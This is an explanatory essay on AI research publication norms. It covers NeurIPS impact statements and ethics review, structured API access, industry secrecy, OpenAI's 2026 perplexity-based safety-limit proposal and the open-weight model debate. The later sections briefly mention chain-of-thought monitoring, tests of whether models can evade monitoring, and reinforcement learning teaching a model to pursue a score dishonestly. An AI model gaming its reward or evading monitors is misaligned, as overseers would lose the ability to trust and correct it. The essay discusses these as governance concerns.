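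Once the requirement existed, Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI published a guide to writing impact statements, with examples and questions to help authors think through the successive layers of a technology's impact. NeurIPS linked to it as one of two unofficial guides. Dafoe and Shevlane were among its seven authors, so Shevlane later criticized a scheme he had tried to help.

The organisers credit Hecht's proposal and the complaints of 2019 for the requirement. Researchers close to the catastrophic-risk centres helped implement it, but there is little sign that they caused it.

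### Ethics review in 2020

An ordinary reviewer, or the area chair overseeing the reviews, could flag a paper for ethical concerns. If the paper was otherwise likely to be accepted, the organisers sent it to the ethics reviewers. Acceptance then depended on their approval, as Michael Littman explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020).

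The instructions to authors were confusing. The conference's FAQ said that no paper would be rejected solely because of its impact statement, while the call for papers said that papers could be rejected on ethical grounds. The organisers seem to have meant that a bad statement could not get a paper rejected, but a good one might help a paper that raised concerns get accepted. They deliberately left open what counted as a harm, hoping that the first year's statements would set precedents.

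Thirteen papers went through ethics review in a year when the conference accepted about 1,900. The organisers rejected four of the thirteen and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic datasets. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) dates the power to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds to 2021, but the four rejections suggest that the organisers were already using it.

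### What the authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. Their average length was 169 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

The rules allowed researchers to opt out if their work was very theoretical, and they did so for about 10 per cent of all papers, including 25 per cent of theory papers and 2 per cent of papers on applications. These figures rely partly on judgement, because Ashurst and colleagues read every statement of 60 words or fewer to decide whether it was an opt-out, and found 74 of them ambiguous.

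The length of impact statements varied by subject. Statements in the 12 papers on computational biology averaged 255 words, while those in the 96 on computer vision averaged 166, slightly below the average for the whole conference. Vision research has obvious uses in surveillance. A doctoral student told Shevlane that friends who worked on autonomous weapons would probably be ostracised, but that many people did vision research very close to surveillance and defence without anyone giving it much thought.

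Authors also emphasized positive effects more than negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues found that the average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and that synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". Counting words is a crude measure, since "positive" and "negative" also have technical meanings in machine learning.

Nanayakkara and colleagues instead read the statements for their content. They put the papers in random order and sorted passages into themes, stopping after 300 statements, when further ones added little. They then went back and counted how many statements mentioned each type of impact.

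| Type of impact | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Labour | 6% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

Catastrophic harm is not among their categories. They describe deliberate misuse as one of their themes but did not count it. One example is a warning that malicious actors could use a paper's technology for fake news and impersonation. The nearest figure is the 6 per cent for media, but it leaves out other kinds of misuse and includes at least one paper that offered a way to detect harmful articles.

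Some authors gave reasons not to worry. One group wrote that its method only improved on existing capabilities, so it was unlikely to help anyone misuse already available technology. This may have been true of that paper, but the field advances in small steps, so nearly everyone in it could write the same thing.

### From statements to a checklist

The chairs of the 2021 conference dropped the compulsory statement after concluding, according to Ashurst and colleagues, that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors instead filled in a checklist, mostly about good scientific practice, that asked whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. They could put this discussion anywhere in the paper and got an extra page for it. The guidance's examples included malicious uses such as disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance.

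The chairs had consulted widely, and one of their sources was a workshop at the 2020 conference, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2020). Its five organisers came from both sides of the field and included Carolyn Ashurst, the first author of the Oxford guide; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning that humans could lose control of advanced AI; and Deborah Raji, who went on to help run ethics review at the next two conferences. The workshop gave people concerned with catastrophic risk a way to reach the conference chairs, though the change they are known to have influenced loosened the requirement.

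NeurIPS expanded its ethics review in 2021. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) reported that the conference had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and now sent them every flagged paper, whatever its chances of acceptance. They called the process "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions to the main conference. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes, which they all did, and rejected one because its authors could not have fixed the problems in time.

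The flagging was inconsistent. As part of a wider experiment, the organisers gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one match, so the committees agreed a little about what was worrying. The ethics reviewers also disagreed on about a quarter of the papers that received two ethics reviews, with one reviewer seeing an ethical issue and the other seeing none.

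Most of the common problems that Bengio and colleagues listed involved privacy, consent, bias and the treatment of paid workers, but a few were close to the concerns of the 2018 report on malicious use. Some authors had published attacks on software already in public use without first properly warning its makers. Others had built systems that could generate realistic fake content without thinking enough about the consequences. In some cases the ethics reviewers recommended restricting the distribution of data or code, the kind of measure that advocates of cautious publication had in mind.

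A year later, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 419 flagged papers in the main part of the conference. In 115 cases the reviewer chose no category of concern, and the ethics chairs found no apparent problem in 103 of these. The chairs wanted norms that would educate researchers about harms and dual uses without penalising them. Some participants still did not know whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper.

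Other conferences had adopted similar measures by 2022. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) encouraged authors to include an ethics statement and let reviewers flag papers, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) expected authors to point out and address any risks of their work. Several large conferences on language processing held ethics reviews. Authors across much of AI research had come to expect questions about the harm their work might do, but none of these rules created a general expectation that they would withhold dangerous results.

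### Why conferences rarely stop a paper

Physicists once tried to use a journal in this way. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, helped persuade colleagues to hold back their results on nuclear fission. They would send their papers to the *Physical Review*, which would delay publication but record the date of receipt so that the authors could claim credit later. The scheme failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*.

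Shevlane uses this episode to show that AI conferences did not try to control risk directly. In his view, ethics review mostly governs what researchers write about risk, because peer review is poorly suited to controlling the risk itself.

Ethics review is difficult partly because reviewers judge papers one at a time. Most NeurIPS papers slightly improve general-purpose methods, and their effects depend on what others later combine with them. Backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a neural network's weights during training, became known through a 1986 paper. Its importance was not clear until computers were far more powerful, so no reviewer in 1986 could have predicted the consequences.

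This makes it especially hard to discuss catastrophic risk. A paper submitted to ICLR 2022 stated that its work was relevant to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and that such a system might escape human control. A reviewer objected that the statement lacked nuance and asked for the implications of the paper itself. The researchers deleted the warning and wrote that they could not foresee any negative social impact. The reviewer's request was reasonable for a single paper, but it led the researchers to remove the only risk they had raised. The NeurIPS organiser whom Shevlane interviewed also thought it unhelpful to ask theorists for "long range, existential risk sort of speculation", because the chain of causes was too long for anyone to act on.

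Authors also have good reason to write bland statements, since an opinion about ethics could give reviewers another reason to reject the paper. An academic told Shevlane that people therefore stuck to uncontroversial subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Nanayakkara and colleagues' counts only partly support this, since more authors wrote about bias and privacy than about either of those. Several of Shevlane's interviewees suspected that lawyers and press officers checked company researchers' statements to avoid headlines about what the company had admitted.

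Rejection is too harsh for organisers to use often. An AI safety researcher told Shevlane that the most dangerous papers are roughly the best ones, because they advance AI capabilities the most. A conference that rejected its best papers would soon lose its authors. NeurIPS gave a Best Paper award, for example, to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, even though the company had delayed releasing the paper for fear of speeding up progress in AI, and critics worried about the model's biases and potential for misuse.

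Even rejecting a paper on ethical grounds would often come too late to keep people from reading it. Researchers commonly post their papers on a preprint server at about the time they submit them, and the conferences generally tolerate this.

Finally, authors seldom know who is using their ideas and cannot stop them. They can only add a warning, which people may not read. A company that offers a model through its own interface, by contrast, can see what customers are building and cut off their access.

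The easiest way to answer an ethics reviewer's objection is to change the paper's text. A 2021 paper presented a method for identifying people by how they play chess, and implied that similar methods would work on other kinds of behaviour. After ethics reviewers objected, the paper gained a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting in which to study the risks of such identification. The method stayed the same, and the chairs accepted the paper. In another case, a reviewer criticised a paper on text generation for breezy optimism about fighting misinformation, and the final version copied the reviewer's wording.

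Shevlane took detailed notes on only 14 papers and their reviews from 2021, so his examples are too few to establish how often this happened. The restrictions on data and code that Bengio and colleagues mention suggest that some reviews went further. But even the organisers said that in many cases reviewers only asked for more discussion. The process rejected one of more than 9,000 submissions, so it did little to keep dangerous work out of circulation.

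### The case for reflection

Defenders of the scheme could accept most of this. One researcher conceded on Twitter that a single paper might be the wrong scale for thinking about social impact, but argued that most people would never think about it unless it was part of the scientific process somewhere. The organisers of the 2021 conference also wanted to make researchers more thoughtful, which might affect the projects they chose later. If that is the aim, the number of rejections doesn't show whether the scheme works.

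Some evidence favours the requirement, which clearly got researchers to write about a subject they had usually ignored. Three-quarters of the theory papers in 2020 included some discussion of impact, though researchers could have written that it did not apply. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that an earlier study of influential machine-learning papers had found almost no open discussion of benefits or harms to society, whereas the impact statements contained a good deal.

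It is much less clear that the requirement to write impact statements changed how researchers thought. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The majority spent less than two hours on their statement. Some valued the exercise for making them reflect, but others called it a burden or compared it to writing fiction. The sample was small, and the survey took place in the requirement's first year, when it was still unfamiliar.

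Nanayakkara and colleagues also concluded from the wording of the statements that most authors had written them near the end of their projects, when it was too late to do the research differently. This may have been unavoidable in 2020, because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was well advanced. The team thought it was too early to tell whether the rule had led anyone to change direction, and suggested interviewing researchers and comparing statements over several years. In 2021 authors responded to 31 per cent of the ethics reviews, and some told the organisers that the feedback had helped them improve their papers, but this does not show whether the reviews affected what they worked on next.

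### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

While the conferences were experimenting, the Partnership on AI was preparing the publication guidance that CSER cites in its impact case study. It released the guidance in May 2021 as a white paper, Lindley and Campbell's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which makes six recommendations for responsible publication to individual researchers, leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals. The white paper also lists signs that research may carry higher risk. Shevlane notes that one of these is a shift in the field's basic assumptions.

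On its page about the project, the Partnership on AI expected that publishing as openly as possible would be the responsible choice in most cases. Where there was a risk, it suggested treating openness as a matter of degree. Besides staged release and selective sharing, it described timed release, in which researchers commit to a publication date but give others time to prepare, and evented release, in which they wait for an event such as another group coming close to publishing similar work.

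The Partnership recognised that such measures would usually only delay misuse or make it harder. It shared Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about applying the rules of computer security to AI research, and added that it is unclear whom to notify about a capability such as making realistic fake videos. A researcher could alert people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that work.

Publishing an impact statement might prompt someone to cause the harms it lists, a kind of risk that Bostrom called an attention hazard. The Partnership on AI asked whether authors could submit their discussion of harms in confidence along with the paper. This would reduce the risk but also prevent other researchers from checking the discussion or learning from it.

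Only conferences and funders could solve several of the problems on the Partnership's list. If a team withheld its training data because it thought releasing it would be irresponsible, a conference that required public data might reject the paper. A researcher who kept a discovery quiet might lose the credit, because there was no way to register it without publishing. Szilard's arrangement with the *Physical Review* had been designed to solve that problem. The Partnership also repeated the 2018 report's warning that a company might protect its intellectual property and call it social responsibility.

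CSER's share in this work is hard to establish beyond the case study's own account. Lancaster University's catalogue credits the white paper to Joseph Lindley and Rosie Campbell. Campbell had also helped organise the 2020 workshop that the NeurIPS chairs consulted, so the Partnership's thinking may have reached the conference that way.

The white paper came too late to have inspired the impact statements, which NeurIPS had introduced the year before. On its page, the Partnership mentions the NeurIPS requirement as a recent development and invites organisations to email for advice on putting the recommendations into practice, but this does not show that any did. There is somewhat better evidence that the conference's example spread. According to Luccioni and colleagues, who ran the NeurIPS process and had an interest in its reputation, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had all set up substantial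 ethics reviews of their own by 2022 and cited that process as an impetus. Internal reviews of this kind can begin before a project does, when researchers can still change what they are going to build.

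## Training details and access, from GPT-3 to OpenAI's 2026 disclosures

A company that keeps a model on its own computers has more control over it than a conference has over a paper. The leading developers increasingly did this from 2020, and from 2023 they also stopped explaining how they had built their models. Then in November 2026 OpenAI, citing safety, published figures on its training progress that such companies normally keep as trade secrets.

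### GPT-3's interface

Shevlane borrows the term "knowledge-control regime" from Stephen Hilgartner's study of the Human Genome Project to describe how AI researchers traditionally shared their work. A knowledge-control regime is the set of rules, formal or informal, that determine who may do what with a piece of knowledge, such as patents or a therapist's duty of confidentiality. In AI research, a published idea belonged to everyone, and its authors could demand only a citation. Colleagues also expected them to release their software so that others could check and build on it. Shevlane writes that AI systems travelled the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people treated them as scientific knowledge rather than hazardous machines.

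In May 2020 OpenAI published a long paper describing the design and training of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, but it broke with this custom by not releasing the weights. In June it opened an application programming interface (API), which people had to apply to use. OpenAI gave three main reasons for offering an API instead of the weights: sales would pay for its research, few others could afford to run such a large model, and it could respond more easily to misuse.

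Someone who downloads a model runs it on their own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used. With an API, the model stays on the developer's servers, which receive the user's text and send back the result. Every request comes from an account the developer can identify, so it can keep logs and search them for signs of misuse, such as a spam campaign. It can also cap the number of requests, filter what the model writes, or insist on approving a customer's product before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. If a decision turns out badly, the developer can close the account, change the rules or withdraw the model. OpenAI could do none of this with GPT-2 once the weights were public.

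Shevlane calls two of the advantages "risk disaggregation" and "iteration". With GPT-2, OpenAI had to decide whether each version was safe enough to release to everyone. With an interface, it could approve a tool that summarises documents and refuse one that writes political posts, though both use the same model. It could also begin with strict rules and relax them as it learned how customers used the model.

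Keeping a model behind an interface protects the public only as long as nobody releases an equally capable one. Shevlane discusses the "compute moat", the cost of the computing power that a rival would need to train a comparable model. This cost was far higher for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, but developers of open-weight models eventually met it.

The 2018 report on malicious use had already discussed this arrangement, which it called central access licensing. But selling access to software on a company's own servers is also an ordinary business model. In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft, its largest investor, an exclusive licence to the technology behind GPT-3. Concern about misuse could explain sharing a model with one trusted partner, but it doesn't obviously explain making the licence exclusive. Shevlane developed his theory of structured access by studying GPT-3, so the theory helps explain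 the practice but did not cause it.

At this stage, companies often published their methods even when they withheld their models. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, described the architecture and training in detail, although Google did not release the weights. Such details made the results more credible, and researchers wanted credit for their work.

### GPT-4's technical report

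OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report that did not give the model's size. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, drew attention to a paragraph in which the company declined to disclose the architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

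Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the technology site The Verge that, of the two reasons, safety was not yet as important as competition, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly in its early years. Two months later, Google published a report on PaLM 2 that left out the model's size and architectural details, both of which it had given for the first PaLM.

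Since GPT-2, the safety argument had shifted from misuse by criminals, which the 2018 report had emphasised, to the close race that Bostrom had described. A fraudster gains little from a description of GPT-4's architecture, because he could not afford to train such a model. The people who could use the details worked for other large companies or for governments.

OpenAI's motive for withholding training details is hard to identify, because a company would want its rivals to stay behind whether it sincerely feared a race or only wanted to make money. OpenAI did publish a system card with GPT-4 that described dangerous answers the model had given before safety training, which is consistent with sincere fear. But a system card also reassures customers and gives competitors little they can use. OpenAI's own chief scientist had ranked competition first among the reasons, and there is little reason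 to doubt his ranking.

### Google DeepMind's delays

The restrictions reported at Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging its two main AI laboratories, are more revealing because they depended on what a paper said. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The newspaper's sources said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made its Gemini models look worse than others.

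Commercial secrecy explains both kinds of reluctance. Fear of misuse might explain the first but not the second, because a comparison unfavorable to Gemini would not help an attacker and might help users choose a safer product. One researcher also said that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT to avoid seeming hostile. A person close to Google DeepMind disputed this, saying that the company routinely published such work under a responsible disclosure policy. The evidence comes mainly from anonymous current and former staff, but their account matches what Sutskever had said publicly about OpenAI.

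### What the Transparency Index measured

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a team led from Stanford University, tracks disclosure across the industry. Its researchers choose 100 items a developer could disclose and score each developer by how many it discloses adequately. The items cover how a company built its model, what the model can do, and how people use it.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average out of 100 |
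|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The averages are not strictly comparable from year to year. For the first edition, the team searched for public information. In 2024 it asked developers to submit reports, and some disclosed information for the first time, which accounts for part of the rise. In 2025 the team changed many of the questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so some of the fall reflects harder questions and a different group of companies.

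In 2025 companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people used their models and with what effects. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company's entry in the index, lists the five largest sources of new data that people had produced for the model as "Not disclosed", with a score of zero.

A list of data suppliers would help a competitor, and possibly someone preparing a copyright claim, but it is unlikely to help a terrorist. Aggregate figures on how customers use a model would be no more dangerous, and would help people assess risks. A norm of caution about misuse would not lead companies to withhold this information. IBM scored 95 in the same edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so competition did not make every company equally secretive.

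### The cost to outside scientists

Scientists who use a model through an interface depend on the company that runs it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its model for writing computer code, three days' notice that it would shut the model down. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred papers had used Codex and that nobody would be able to reproduce their results. After complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could keep using Codex through a special programme, but they still needed the company's permission to check one another's work.

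The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 raised the same difficulty with a much more capable model. Laboratories using Fable 5 had no copy of the model to keep using, whereas a laboratory that has downloaded an open-weight model can finish its experiment whatever happens to the developer.

Continued access may also be too shallow for some research. A scientist who wants to know why a model gave an answer may need to examine its weights or internal calculations, but an ordinary interface returns only text. Rowan Zellers had run into this problem with GPT-2. Shevlane distinguishes the scope of access (who gets it and for which projects) from its depth (how much of the model they can inspect or change). He considers research on how people were using GPT-3 a missed opportunity. OpenAI was in the best position to know because the requests passed through its servers, and the monitoring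 that made the interface safer could also have supplied the data.

None of this makes structured access a mistake. A company could offer it with long notice periods, archived versions and deeper access for vetted scientists, though this would cost money and somewhat weaken security.

### OpenAI's record of log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It contained the company's internal record of how well its models had learned to predict text, starting with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

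Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, teaching it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then test it on held-out text that was not used in training. If the test text has *N* tokens, and the model gave the token that actually came next in position *i* a probability of *pᵢ*, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

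This quantity is also called cross-entropy loss, or simply loss. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity itself.

Suppose the text is three tokens long and the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.303, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.46. The perplexity is about 4.3, so the model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing each time among slightly more than four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

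OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase. The table converts the company's figures into a typical probability for the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean), assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more |
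| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.7 | about 50% |

Pachocki argues that large changes in ability accompanied these seemingly small steps. GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing before it answered, a technique known as chain of thought. Below a score of 0.8, the models became far more capable in mathematics and cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and that it began getting answers one after another when it switched to a model at about 0.76. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki says this is also true of the next range, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that emerge there.

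### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to promise not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having software or people read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. An industry standard would set the first limit and the milestones developers had to reach before crossing it, and further limits would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a number for the first limit or a date.

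The urgency came from AI's growing part in its own development. Pachocki thought that human or AI researchers could make many fundamental discoveries about pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that monitoring would probably not improve fast enough to keep up. He believed a limit based on perplexity would work no matter how much of the research AI was doing, because it applies to the resulting model. A limit on computing power would miss a discovery that let a developer train a better model with the same computers.

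OpenAI conceded in the post that publishing the record gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Rivals learned how good OpenAI's pretraining was and how fast it was improving, including the result for an unreleased model, but not the architecture, data or methods, which OpenAI had also withheld from GPT-4's report.

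### Objections to the measure

The scores are hard to compare between companies because each tests its models on its own data and may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative log-probabilities add up to 120 for both. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 100, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.2, though neither model is better. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary alone can change the score. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

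Even OpenAI's own curve may have this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the company did not correct for a change of tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but accepted it was possible, because OpenAI had little held-out data. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the test text is OpenAI's private code.

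A lower score does not always mean a more accurate model either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models answer two yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 both times, so it gets both questions right and has a log-perplexity of 0.67. The second gives the right answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.4. It gets one question wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.46 because its high confidence on the other lowers the average.

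According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself listed the difficulty of comparison as a weakness. Another was that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that score, a small improvement may mean a large gain in ability, which would make it hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be.

The most serious objection is that perplexity doesn't measure the effect of whatever developers do after pretraining. The main technique at this later stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

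Anthropic argued directly against using loss alone. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan also set OpenAI's figures beside scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

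| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

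A limit that applied only to pretraining might also lead companies to build smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan thought this could be less safe, because a badly designed task can teach a model to pursue the score dishonestly, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

He preferred to combine a capability score measured after all training with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so the two disagreed mainly about whether perplexity should be the main limit, not about having limits. Kaplan's examples are a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone, but a weaker argument against using it as one of several limits, since reinforcement learning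 can achieve more when it starts from a better pretrained model.

### Who has followed

Anthropic is the only other developer known to have published a comparable record by early December 2026, and it did so within two weeks. Its curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to systems it had not released. Because Anthropic uses its own data and units, readers can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which was less than outsiders had assumed. He gave only this upper bound and did not say which models exceeded it, but training compute was one of the details OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4.

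Neither Google nor Meta is known to have followed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, called for urgent progress on safety at about the same time, but Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reports no figures from him. No company had accepted OpenAI's proposed limit, which still had no number.

People concerned with catastrophic risk were among the first to praise the disclosure. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, hoped other companies would do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores, and Anthropic did so four days later. The timing suggests outside pressure may have influenced Anthropic, but Kaplan presented his curve as a response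 to Pachocki.

The 2018 report asked whether researchers should sometimes publish less. By 2026 these advocates wanted companies to publish more about how capable their models were, while still protecting the methods. OpenAI's figures could cause the closer race that Bostrom feared if a rival sees from them that it is behind. The argument for publishing them anyway is that companies cannot agree to slow down together without knowing how fast each is progressing.

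OpenAI may have had other motives for its disclosure. California had sued the company a week earlier, alleging that it developed AI models without necessary safeguards, so it had good reason to look responsible. But the disclosure also continued an effort that began before the lawsuit. In September OpenAI had released data on how much its models contributed to its own research, and *Research acceleration: the view inside OpenAI* expressed the hope that this would "establish a norm of public disclosure". Commercial secrecy cannot explain why OpenAI then gave competitors its loss curve, though it still explains most of what the company left out.

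## Open-weight models and the call for restraint

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that an interface provides. In 2023, researchers concerned with catastrophic risk therefore asked developers not to publish the weights of the most capable models, at least at first. They set no end date, and other academics disputed their evidence.

### The case against irreversible release

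*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the case for restraint. It covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most AI, and that existing models were arguably not capable enough to cause the worst harms. They worried that models likely to appear in the near future might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

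Like Shevlane and Dafoe, Seger and colleagues doubted that the security benefits of open software would carry over to very capable models. Anyone who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, and no known method reliably prevents this. They may also give the model new harmful abilities through further training. A model can therefore pass a sound safety test and still become dangerous after release.

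The developer also cannot undo the release. If someone finds a serious flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it, and an attacker who benefits from the flaw will keep the old one.

Seger and colleagues thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in safer ways, such as staged release or structured access for researchers and auditors, though they admitted that these had shortcomings. They recommended that developers rigorously assess the risks of any highly capable model, including how others might retrain it, before making its weights public. They said governments should compel developers who would not do this voluntarily, for example through licensing, liability or fines.

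The group overlapped with earlier advocates. Shevlane and Shahar Avin, second author of the 2018 report on malicious use, commented on a draft. So did Stella Biderman and Peter Cihon, who soon afterwards helped write a paper that challenged the evidence for restraint.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) came from a group led by researchers at Princeton and Stanford, including Kapoor and Narayanan, who had criticized OpenAI's plan to shut down Codex. Some of their co-authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, so the group was no more neutral than Seger's. The paper agreed that nobody can recall published weights and that users can train away safeguards, but argued that one cannot tell from these facts how much danger a release adds. It proposed judging releases by their marginal risk, the extra risk compared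 with closed models or existing technology such as web search.

They proposed six steps for assessing it and applied them to the possibility of attackers using open models to find software flaws automatically.

| Step | Finding flaws in software, as of early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | The attackers range from lone hackers to governments. |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools. They need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. |
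| Describe existing defences | Defenders run the same tools first, use several layers of protection and pay people who report flaws. |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | The researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. A closed model is easier to monitor, but its owner may struggle to tell an attacker from a security tester. |
| Consider how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use AI too, and know their own systems better. |
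| State the assumptions | Defenders will keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models will not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case but high for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already used open image models to make vast numbers of these images, and they could adapt the models to depict a particular person and run the software on a laptop.

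Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, for example, lacked evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study could still be right but was not enough on its own to show that open models made society less safe.

The method has limits, most of which they acknowledged. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes control, so their findings do not address the advocates' concern about existential risk.

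Supporters and opponents of restricting open-weight models disagreed more about who should have to prove their case than about the models of 2023. Evidence of misuse usually appears only after people have the weights, when it is too late to withdraw them. But restricting weights without such evidence would give up real benefits to prevent a harm that might never happen.

### NTIA's decision and US policy since

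President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Department of Commerce to report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. In July 2024, the agency chose monitoring and advised against restricting the models then available (NTIA, 2024).

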